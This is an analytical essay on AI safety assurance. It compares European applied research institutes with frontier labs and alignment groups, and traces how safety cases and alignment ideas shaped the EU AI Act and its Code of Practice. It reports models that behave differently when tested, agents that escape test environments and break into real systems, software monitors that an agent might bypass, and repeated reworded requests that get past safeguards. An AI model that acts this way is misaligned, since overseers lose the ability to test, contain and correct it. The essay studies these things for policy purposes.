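Comparing the institutes' research agendas and publications with those of frontier labs and academic alignment groups can show which ideas are typical of the institutes. If one of those ideas appears in a European standard, it more plausibly came from an institute than from a lab. The comparison cannot show that the standards committee took the idea from an institute, because different groups can reach the same idea independently.

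### Six agendas from 2025 and 2026

The Fraunhofer IAIS press release *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025) announced a new department for AI assurance and assessments. The institute's director, Stefan Wrobel, said it was created because companies wanted quality assurance that was technically sound, legally secure and economical. The department's customers include medium-sized firms, large corporations, public authorities, and companies that sell tests and certificates. Helping them apply the AI Act is an important part of its work.

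The press release also describes the IAIS assessment catalogue as a kind of gold standard in Germany that has entered international standardisation, but it names no standard and gives no number of users. It credits IAIS with leading the KI-Absicherung project, although Volkswagen led the consortium and IAIS was deputy leader. Such publicity is good evidence of what an institute wants to be known for, but it is evidence of influence only if other documents support it.

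IRT SystemX gives a more political reason for its work. In its statement of aims, it presents industrial AI as a "third way" that would make Europe more autonomous. The statement is undated but must be from September 2025 or later, because it mentions the European Trustworthy AI Association.

OpenAI's agenda concerns its own models. Its governance framework of May 2026 covers catastrophic risks as defined in California's frontier AI law and systemic risks as defined in the AI Act. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes a "new era" has begun in which this is necessary. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents involving misaligned models.

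Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its broader strategy in a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He may be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this belief because it sells frontier models.

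Academic groups disagree among themselves. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them in Montreal, warned that AI agents trained to imitate or please people could deceive them or resist being switched off. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. A month later, safety engineers at the University of York argued in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) that safety is a property of a system in its context, and that a single argument should cover everything from the training data to the effects on society.

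| | Applied institutes | Frontier labs | Academic alignment groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Injury, unfair treatment, unreliable products | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | Loss of control over capable AI |
| Object examined | An application, or the process of building it | A model and the company's safeguards | A model, an agent or a way of training it |
| Evidence accepted | Tests in the intended use, proofs of narrow properties, documents | Capability tests, attempts to break safeguards, monitoring records | Experiments, mathematical proofs, conceptual arguments |
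| Typical output | Catalogues, tools, certificates | Risk reports, safety frameworks, research papers | Papers, test environments |
| Funder | Governments, the EU, client companies | Investors and customers | Universities, research councils, philanthropists |
| Audience | Manufacturers, assessors, standards committees | Governments, the public, the company's own managers | Other researchers, labs, governments |

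York does not fit neatly into any column. It is a university group, but its methods are closer to those of the institutes, and it receives money from Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity. The table also simplifies the labs, which publish alignment research too. Its source documents serve different purposes, so a focus on customers in a press release written for them, or on risks in a 186-page risk report, is to be expected.

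The differences between the institutes and the labs correspond fairly closely to how each is funded. IAIS answers questions that clients ask about their products, while a lab answers questions about a model that only it can fully examine. The institutes' agenda therefore matches the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the labs' agenda matches its rules for general-purpose models. This match makes the institutes' influence on the high-risk rules more likely, but legislators may have divided the subject this way for their own reasons, and the institutes may have followed the law.

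### What literature reviews count as AI safety

A few agendas cannot show what a whole field works on. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to find out by searching Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. Their search, completed on 1 November 2023, covered titles, abstracts and keywords. A paper had to contain a term such as "AI" or "machine learning", a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "operate".

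This produced 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, the researchers kept 383, about one in seven.

They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, from most to least common: noise and outliers in data, lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks, data that change over time, and undesirable behaviour. The last type includes papers on superintelligence and on agents that tamper with their own reward. The mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences falls under lack of control, so alignment research is spread over several types.

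Most papers that proposed algorithms tested them by experiment, and about a tenth of all the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. Relatively few tested robots or other physical systems in the real world. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety grew out of ordinary technological safety and is much broader than preventing human extinction.

The breadth of the field is convincing, but the ranking depends heavily on the search terms. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if it copes with noise and outliers, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on those topics. A search for "deception" or "oversight" would have produced a different ranking.

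The same search could easily miss the institutes' work. Neither database is designed to collect project reports, assessment catalogues or standards. A German report on "Absicherung" or a French one on "IA de confiance" contains none of the required words unless it has an English abstract. The AI search terms include neither "neural network" nor "deep learning", so a paper that proves a property of a neural network might not match. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose contribution was limited to a very particular field of application, which could rule out a method for approving obstacle detection on regional trains. TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, the main documents on AI and functional safety, were not published until 2024.

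One of the 11 starting papers did come from safety engineering, a paper by Bosch engineers on deep learning in safety-critical perception. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search also undercounted the other side, because it largely left out preprints, company publications and the online forums where alignment researchers discuss their work. Their 383 papers therefore cannot show which community is larger or more productive.

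*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) selects literature by method, including works that explicitly connect AI with safety cases or closely related assurance cases and excluding general writing on AI ethics and governance. This approach can bring together engineers and alignment researchers who would never cite each other. But it could still exclude the IAIS catalogue, under which developers argue from evidence to risks but which is not a guide to safety cases. A review that covered the institutes properly would have to search their websites, the final reports of publicly funded projects and the catalogues of standards bodies, in at least three languages.

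### How the safety case reached frontier AI

The safety case is a clear example of a method the labs took from safety engineering. Habli and colleagues trace it to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British nuclear site. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. Offshore oil and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

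In each industry, the regulator set a goal and left operators to show how they would meet it. Operators know their plants best, and detailed rules soon fall behind fast-changing technology. The same reasoning appealed to people working on frontier AI, where a rule about a particular model could be out of date within months.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four ways a developer could argue that a model is safe: it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The paper lists 16 more specific arguments and rates them on how soon anyone could make them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three. Arguments based on monitoring the model and on having it reason in text that people can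 read were among the highest rated.

Later that year, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argued for adopting safety cases. They thought companies could already write rudimentary ones, which both companies and governments could use. They expected safety cases for more capable systems to require significant research breakthroughs, because people can't see how the models work and because they use the models for almost anything.

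Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models.

OpenAI followed on 28 September 2026, publishing its guidelines on safety cases during a pause in training its most capable models. The pause had begun after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. A machine builder usually needs a safety case before selling the machine, but OpenAI wants one before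 training continues because an unfinished model may already be able to do damage.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. But Habli and colleagues point out that even in those industries there is no robust evidence of how well safety cases work, and that people adopt them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

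The continental institutes play only a small part in this history. The regulation that Habli and colleagues describe is British, and so is much of the later research. They cite Simon Burton's work on safety cases for automated driving, but he wrote it while at Bosch. The labs' adoption of safety cases is therefore good evidence that safety engineering influenced frontier AI, but not that Fraunhofer or CEA-List did.

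### Why a general model has no single failure rate

The blade's camera has one task, and engineers can express its safety as dangerous failures per hour. A general-purpose model's failure rate depends on what people ask it to do. In a hypothetical example, a model makes a serious mistake in one of every ten million emails it drafts and in one of every 10,000 server administration tasks. If server work makes up 0.1% of its tasks and email the rest, it makes about two serious mistakes per ten million tasks. If the share of server work rises to 5%, the same model makes about 51, roughly 25 times as many.

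The institutes recommend calculating a separate rate for each use. An engineer can do this for known uses, but providers sell general models before anyone has thought of most of their uses.

Misuse also makes failure rates hard to predict from tests, because averages over ordinary users are a poor guide to what a determined person can do. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon may try very hard to get past its safeguards, whereas an operator who reaches towards the blade is not trying to defeat the camera. If one harmful request in 10,000 gets through, a person who sends 10,000 independently worded requests has a 63% chance of success, and can then share the wording that worked.

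Frontier labs tend to ask what a model can do before they ask how often it fails. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. One is reached when a model could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Habli and colleagues turn this approach into a general argument pattern, whose top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each capability, the developer must show either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that particular controls reduce the risk.

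A capability threshold is easier to apply to an open-ended model than a failure rate is, but a test can't show how much more a model could do once the model solves nearly every task in it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research. A threshold also can't show whether a hospital that uses the model will be safe, because it covers only the model's capabilities.

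### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. The argument rests on eight main claims. Several have rough counterparts in the argument for the blade's camera:

| Question | Blade with a camera | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Have we thought of the dangers? | The hazard analysis covers this machine in the specified workshops | The threat modelling is sufficient |
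| Could the AI do serious harm unnoticed? | Yes, by missing a hand | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Does it usually behave as intended? | The network misses few approaches | Known misalignment does little expected harm; severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely |
| If not, does something stop it? | The light curtain catches the rest | Safeguards are likely, or somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe |
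| How strong is the claim? | Dangerous failures per hour | Verbal estimates such as "somewhat likely" |

The argument follows a familiar order, but its parts are harder to check. An engineer can measure how quickly a light curtain reacts, whereas nobody can let a misaligned model repeatedly attempt a catastrophe to measure how often the safeguards work.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low as of July. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples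 that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement on the rating. A machine that is safe because its light curtain works stays safe when the owner installs a faster blade, provided the curtain still reacts in time. But an argument that the machine is safe because its blade is blunt no longer holds once the blade is sharpened. Anthropic keeps developing more capable models, so a safety argument that relies on limited abilities may not hold for the next one.

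Another set of invented numbers illustrates why METR doubts that a higher risk would be detected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, that a test exposes nine in ten such models, and that well-behaved models always pass. A model that passes then has only a 1.1% chance of being misaligned. But if half of the misaligned models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, the chance is 5.8%. If all of them recognise it, the chance is still 10%, and the test has provided no information. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own argument that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

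The review was only partly independent. METR is a separate organisation, as IEC 61508 would require at the highest stakes. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, although it did neither and METR changed no conclusion. The review also appeared more than two months after the report. A notified body, by contrast, can refuse a certificate that a manufacturer needs before selling a product.

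Anthropic later gave METR much more access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers.

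Still, these reviews leave a better public record than most institute work on standards. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report, arguing that the report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR listed the differences between the two versions and expected Anthropic to revise its public text accordingly. Outsiders can compare the criticism with the revision, but they can't do the same for a proposal that a Fraunhofer engineer makes to JTC 21.

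### What certification can miss

Alignment researchers can object that the institutes' methods test for the wrong kind of failure. Suppose a company builds its recruitment tool on a general model and lets it read applicants' emails. An assessor tests it on 500 CVs, and it summarises all of them correctly. The model may still be able to break into the company's other systems. Testing it on CVs would not reveal this ability, but a hidden instruction in an email might trigger it. The model might also behave better during the assessment than afterwards. If an ordinary image-recognition network fails to detect a man in a grey coat, it does so whether or not it is being tested, so testers can find the fault by repeating the scene. They cannot rely on repeated tests if a system behaves differently when it registers signs of a test.

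Deception is not a realistic worry for most of the systems the institutes have examined. A network that inspects welds, for example, has no representation of an assessor and cannot pursue a plan. The money for testing it for deception would be better spent on collecting photographs of defective welds.

Safety engineers can also reply that the light curtain would stop the blade even if the network were malicious, because the network cannot influence the curtain. This reply is weaker for an agent that writes software, since the monitor is also software and the agent may be able to change or bypass it. The safeguards in Anthropic's report include isolated test environments and code review, but the company rates them as only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from a model with severe, undetected misalignment.

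The objection therefore applies mainly to agents built on frontier models, which are also the products to which the institutes have the least access. Fraunhofer IAIS has acknowledged that such a model needs its own examination, which an assessor hired by the recruitment company normally cannot carry out. The assessor can honestly certify such an application only if somebody else has answered the questions about the model.

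### What research on models can miss

Drawing on decades of research into accidents, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argued in 2022 that safety emerges from a whole system, including its users, managers and regulators. On this view, a lab that makes its model more honest has improved one component, which may not make a hospital using that model any safer.

Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to start the infusion and write the prescription later. An AI system that requires an electronic prescription first would follow the rules but could delay a treatment the patient needs immediately. No test of the model would reveal the fault, because the model would be doing what its designers intended.

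The labs' own record supports part of this criticism. Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers, the programs around the model that screen for dangerous content. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique by York researchers, likewise finds that safety cases from the alignment community neglect hazards that arise over the rest of a system's life.

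Labs no longer study models in isolation. Anthropic's report covers monitoring, code reviews and the security of the model's files, and OpenAI has different safeguards for research, internal use and release. Labs also have good reason to start with the model, because every product built on it inherits its flaws. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. The labs' arguments mostly leave out the customer's organisation, which the labs can't see or control.

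A series of incidents in 2026 shows why AI assurance needs both system safety engineering and alignment research. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. In its own September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A system safety engineer would have cut the connection, and an alignment researcher would want a model that stops when the simulation starts to look real. Either measure might have prevented the break-ins.

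Habli and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They propose that developers show with high confidence that a model does not hide its behaviour or undermine oversight, without calling it safe or unsafe on that basis. Engineers would assess the safety risk once they knew where people would use the model. The argument about the model would then support an argument about the system, which would support one about whether the system's benefits and risks are fairly distributed.

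One of their examples shows how identifying a hazard in the system can lead to a change in training. A model learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Large, sudden changes in the dose can harm patients, and the model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers knew what to correct because they had started from the possible harm to patients. They changed the formula that scores the model during training so that it penalized sudden dose changes, adjusted the model's inputs and retrained it. The figure fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

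The researchers could do this because they controlled both the model and the analysis of its use. With a general-purpose model, the lab controls the training but the hospital knows the hazards, so the hospital would need the lab's evidence about the model and the lab would need information about the hospital's patients. Anthropic withheld much of its most informative evidence from METR's readers for competitive reasons, so a small manufacturer that asks a lab for similar evidence to complete a safety case may not receive much of it.

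## Policy records: how frontier labs and alignment groups reached the AI Act

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires labs to show the European Commission some of the evidence they can withhold from customers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The history of these rules is better documented than that of JTC 21's drafts, because a magazine obtained lobbying papers, the EU institutions published successive texts, and the people who drafted the Code of Practice did so under their own names.

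### How models entered the law

The proposal assigned duties according to a system's intended purpose, and a language model has no single purpose. A company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to show that the whole tool met the law, even if it knew nothing about the model's training. The Council and Parliament changed this in stages:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
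|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by the Council's Slovenian presidency | Putting a general-purpose system on the market does not by itself bring it under the Act |
| December 2022 | Council position | Adapted high-risk requirements for systems that could serve high-risk uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
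| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk |

Governments were already discussing the subject a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the release did not start that discussion. It may, however, have led Parliament to give foundation models their own category in June 2023.

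### What the developers asked for

TIME used freedom of information rules to obtain documents about OpenAI's early requests. Perrigo (2023) reports in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

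In the white paper, OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or pictures could pass for human work. It thought that labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It wanted to make safety updates without waiting for a long assessment, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions, or drafting exam questions that a person then checks. Google and Microsoft similarly wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than those that build the general system.

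Parliament's June 2023 text left out the amendment that OpenAI opposed and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Perrigo concluded that the lobbying appeared to have succeeded. The timing is consistent with that, but other companies had asked for much the same, and the Council adopted its stricter position three months after OpenAI sent the white paper. The June text was also only Parliament's position for the final negotiations.

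The request about job descriptions may have had a more specific effect. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions closely matched what OpenAI wanted. The final Act contains an exemption of this type, but it still classifies tools that filter job applications as high-risk.

In autumn 2023, the main opposition came from European developers. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral at the time. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, initially without penalties. The negotiators kept binding duties but left the details to a code. They also exempted open-source models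 without systemic risk from some documentation duties, which suited companies that published their models, such as Mistral.

Mistral's position resembles Fraunhofer IAIS's later technical argument that an assessor cannot establish the trustworthiness of a model alone. Developers had a commercial reason to prefer this view, because it shifts the cost of compliance to their customers. The resemblance does not show that the institutes supported the campaign, but it shows that the final law departed from their usual approach by regulating the model itself.

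### Researchers, non-profits and a sentence from Bletchley

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked in 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. A group of members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied in April. They distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules tailored to foundation models. This reply is better evidence that the institute reached legislators than a similarity between two texts would be, because the legislators named the letter.

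However, people who disagreed with the alignment groups on much else also wanted the Act to cover these models. In the same month, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 experts, several of them critics of the pause letter, argued against exempting general-purpose AI. They were more concerned with harms already occurring, such as discrimination. The alignment groups were therefore part of a wider coalition, and Parliament might have acted without them.

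Recital 110 in the Act's preamble lists possible systemic risks and refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at the British AI safety summit on 1 November 2023, five weeks before negotiators reached agreement on the Act. The recital attributes the concern to "international approaches", so the wording almost certainly came from the declaration. Alignment researchers had promoted the idea for years, but it reached the law through a declaration by governments. Recitals create no duties of their own but guide the interpretation of the articles, which require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without naming specific risks.

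### Writing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies the missing detail. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in September 2024, 13 in all according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Of the four working groups, one dealt with transparency and copyright and three with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio chaired technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired governance. One of Schaake's vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group close to the alignment community. None of the 13 came from Fraunhofer, CEA-List, IRT SystemX, LNE, TNO or DFKI.

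Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part in drawing up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They commented on drafts from November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the companies privileged access. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the March changes mainly as streamlining and clarification. Participants had until 30 March to comment on it. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the code was due on 2 May but appeared on 10 July.

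Some changes between drafts went beyond streamlining. The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The third draft had four compulsory risks. It made automated research part of loss of control and moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers should merely consider. The institutes' assessment methods cover discrimination better than any other risk on the original list.

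The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. According to Euronews (2025), its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In a policy paper asking Europe to simplify regulation further, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that it had been the first US developer to sign.

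### The safety and security chapter, step by step

Before a lab releases a model that can write and run software, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires it to have a written framework for assessing its models and deciding whether their risks are acceptable. The lab must keep this framework up to date and notify the Commission of it.

It then identifies the risks. It must always examine four: CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal using the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

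The lab analyses each scenario using published research, tests of the model, estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be, and data from use after release. Testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities and must allow for the possibility that it behaves differently during a test. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the lab has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

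The lab then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin. A hypothetical tier might begin when a model can complete half of a type of hacking task. A model that completes 16 of 40 such tasks scores 40%, below the threshold. But with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. A lab with a sensible margin would treat the model as if it had reached the tier.

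The lab may proceed only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, screening the model's inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. Separate security measures protect the model's files from thieves and disloyal employees.

Finally, the lab sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. If something goes wrong after release, the lab must file a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

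The procedure follows the same order as a safety case for the blade, but the lab chooses its own tiers and no table of failure rates limits that choice. *Attachez vos ceintures*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, similarly contrasts the AI Act with aviation rules. Those rules allow a catastrophic failure less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. This limit corresponds to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the strict end of SIL 4.

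### Where the code's terms came from

Several labs had published frameworks before drafting of the code began. Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its critical capability levels in May 2024. All three link stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which correspond almost one to one to the code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but the code kept manipulation, so the drafters did not simply follow the labs' latest policies.

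Other terms come from alignment research. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, resistance to changed goals and power-seeking among the possible causes.

The code's examples of safeguards include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", a phrase that points to a particular source. Bengio used it in a May 2024 paper with David Dalrymple and others, four months before he became chair of the group on technical mitigation. EN 18286 lacks unusual wording of this kind. The code offers these techniques only as an example, and nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a frontier model. A functional safety engineer would find the idea familiar, since a SIL is also a quantitative target.

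| Term in the code | Earlier source | How much the match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Four compulsory risks | OpenAI's framework of 2023 | A fair amount, although Recital 110 also covers most of them |
| Tiers based on capabilities | Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A lot, because EU product law grades products by their use |
| Causes of loss of control | Alignment research | A lot, because the vocabulary is specialised |
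| "High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" | Paper by Bengio, Dalrymple and others | Most of all, because the wording is identical and Bengio chaired the group |
| Independent evaluators | Outside tests of frontier models; product certification | Little, because both traditions use them |
| Incident reports | Article 55 of the AI Act | Little, because the law already required them |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Safety cases in engineering and at the labs | Little about which group supplied the idea |

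*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) shows how hard it is to trace a popular measure to its source. It reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute led the work, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the code's vice-chairs, was a co-author. Incident reporting and the sharing of security information ranked first, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the type of risk. Agreement on outside audits before release ranged from 62% to 87%. The code contains versions of both, but the survey appeared in December 2024, after the first draft, so it is better evidence that experts already supported these measures than that the survey put them into the code.

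METR (2025) has since published a template that labs can use for their own safety frameworks. It draws mainly on the code's safety chapter and only secondarily on the labs' existing policies. A November version (METR, 2025) marks which passages come from the code and which from SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Ideas that the European code took from the labs may therefore return to them in a more binding form.

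### Legal weight and first enforcement

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to prove by other means that it meets the law. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take commitments under the code into account. The code gives no presumption of conformity, which the Commission reserves for harmonised standards. Under the Act, providers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models is published. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026. If it asked CEN and CENELEC to write one, experts from the institutes could help rewrite what Bengio and his colleagues drafted.

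Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to examine it.

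Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* how the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *AI*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, put the number of companies at about 30. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

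The first difficult case concerns the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models and a similar incident in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

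Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, called the Act "product legislation", built around placing something on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a lab could argue that it never meant to test in the real world.

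The Commission's reading makes more sense for safety because a model that can escape its test environment is dangerous before anyone sells it. Gori's reading, however, fits the structure of the Act better. Product law could safely start with the finished machine because a blade is harmless while it is still being designed. Signatories to the code are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law to companies that did not sign it.

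Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The Commission's response will show whether it will enforce the deadlines. Accounts of enforcement published up to early December describe questions and investigations but no fines.

### People and institutes on both tracks

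Alignment researchers now have an official role in enforcement. The European Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel in a personal capacity, for renewable terms of 24 months. A simple majority of the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. An alert allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate a model or demand measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

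Four of the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs sit on the panel: Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. The panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, whose organisations test models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself.

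Applied institutes have a smaller presence. Javier Del Ser has long worked at Tecnalia, a Basque applied research centre, and Dan Saattrup Smart at the Alexandra Institute, a much smaller Danish one. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their appointments are evidence that these institutes have expertise, but not that the institutes themselves have a role.

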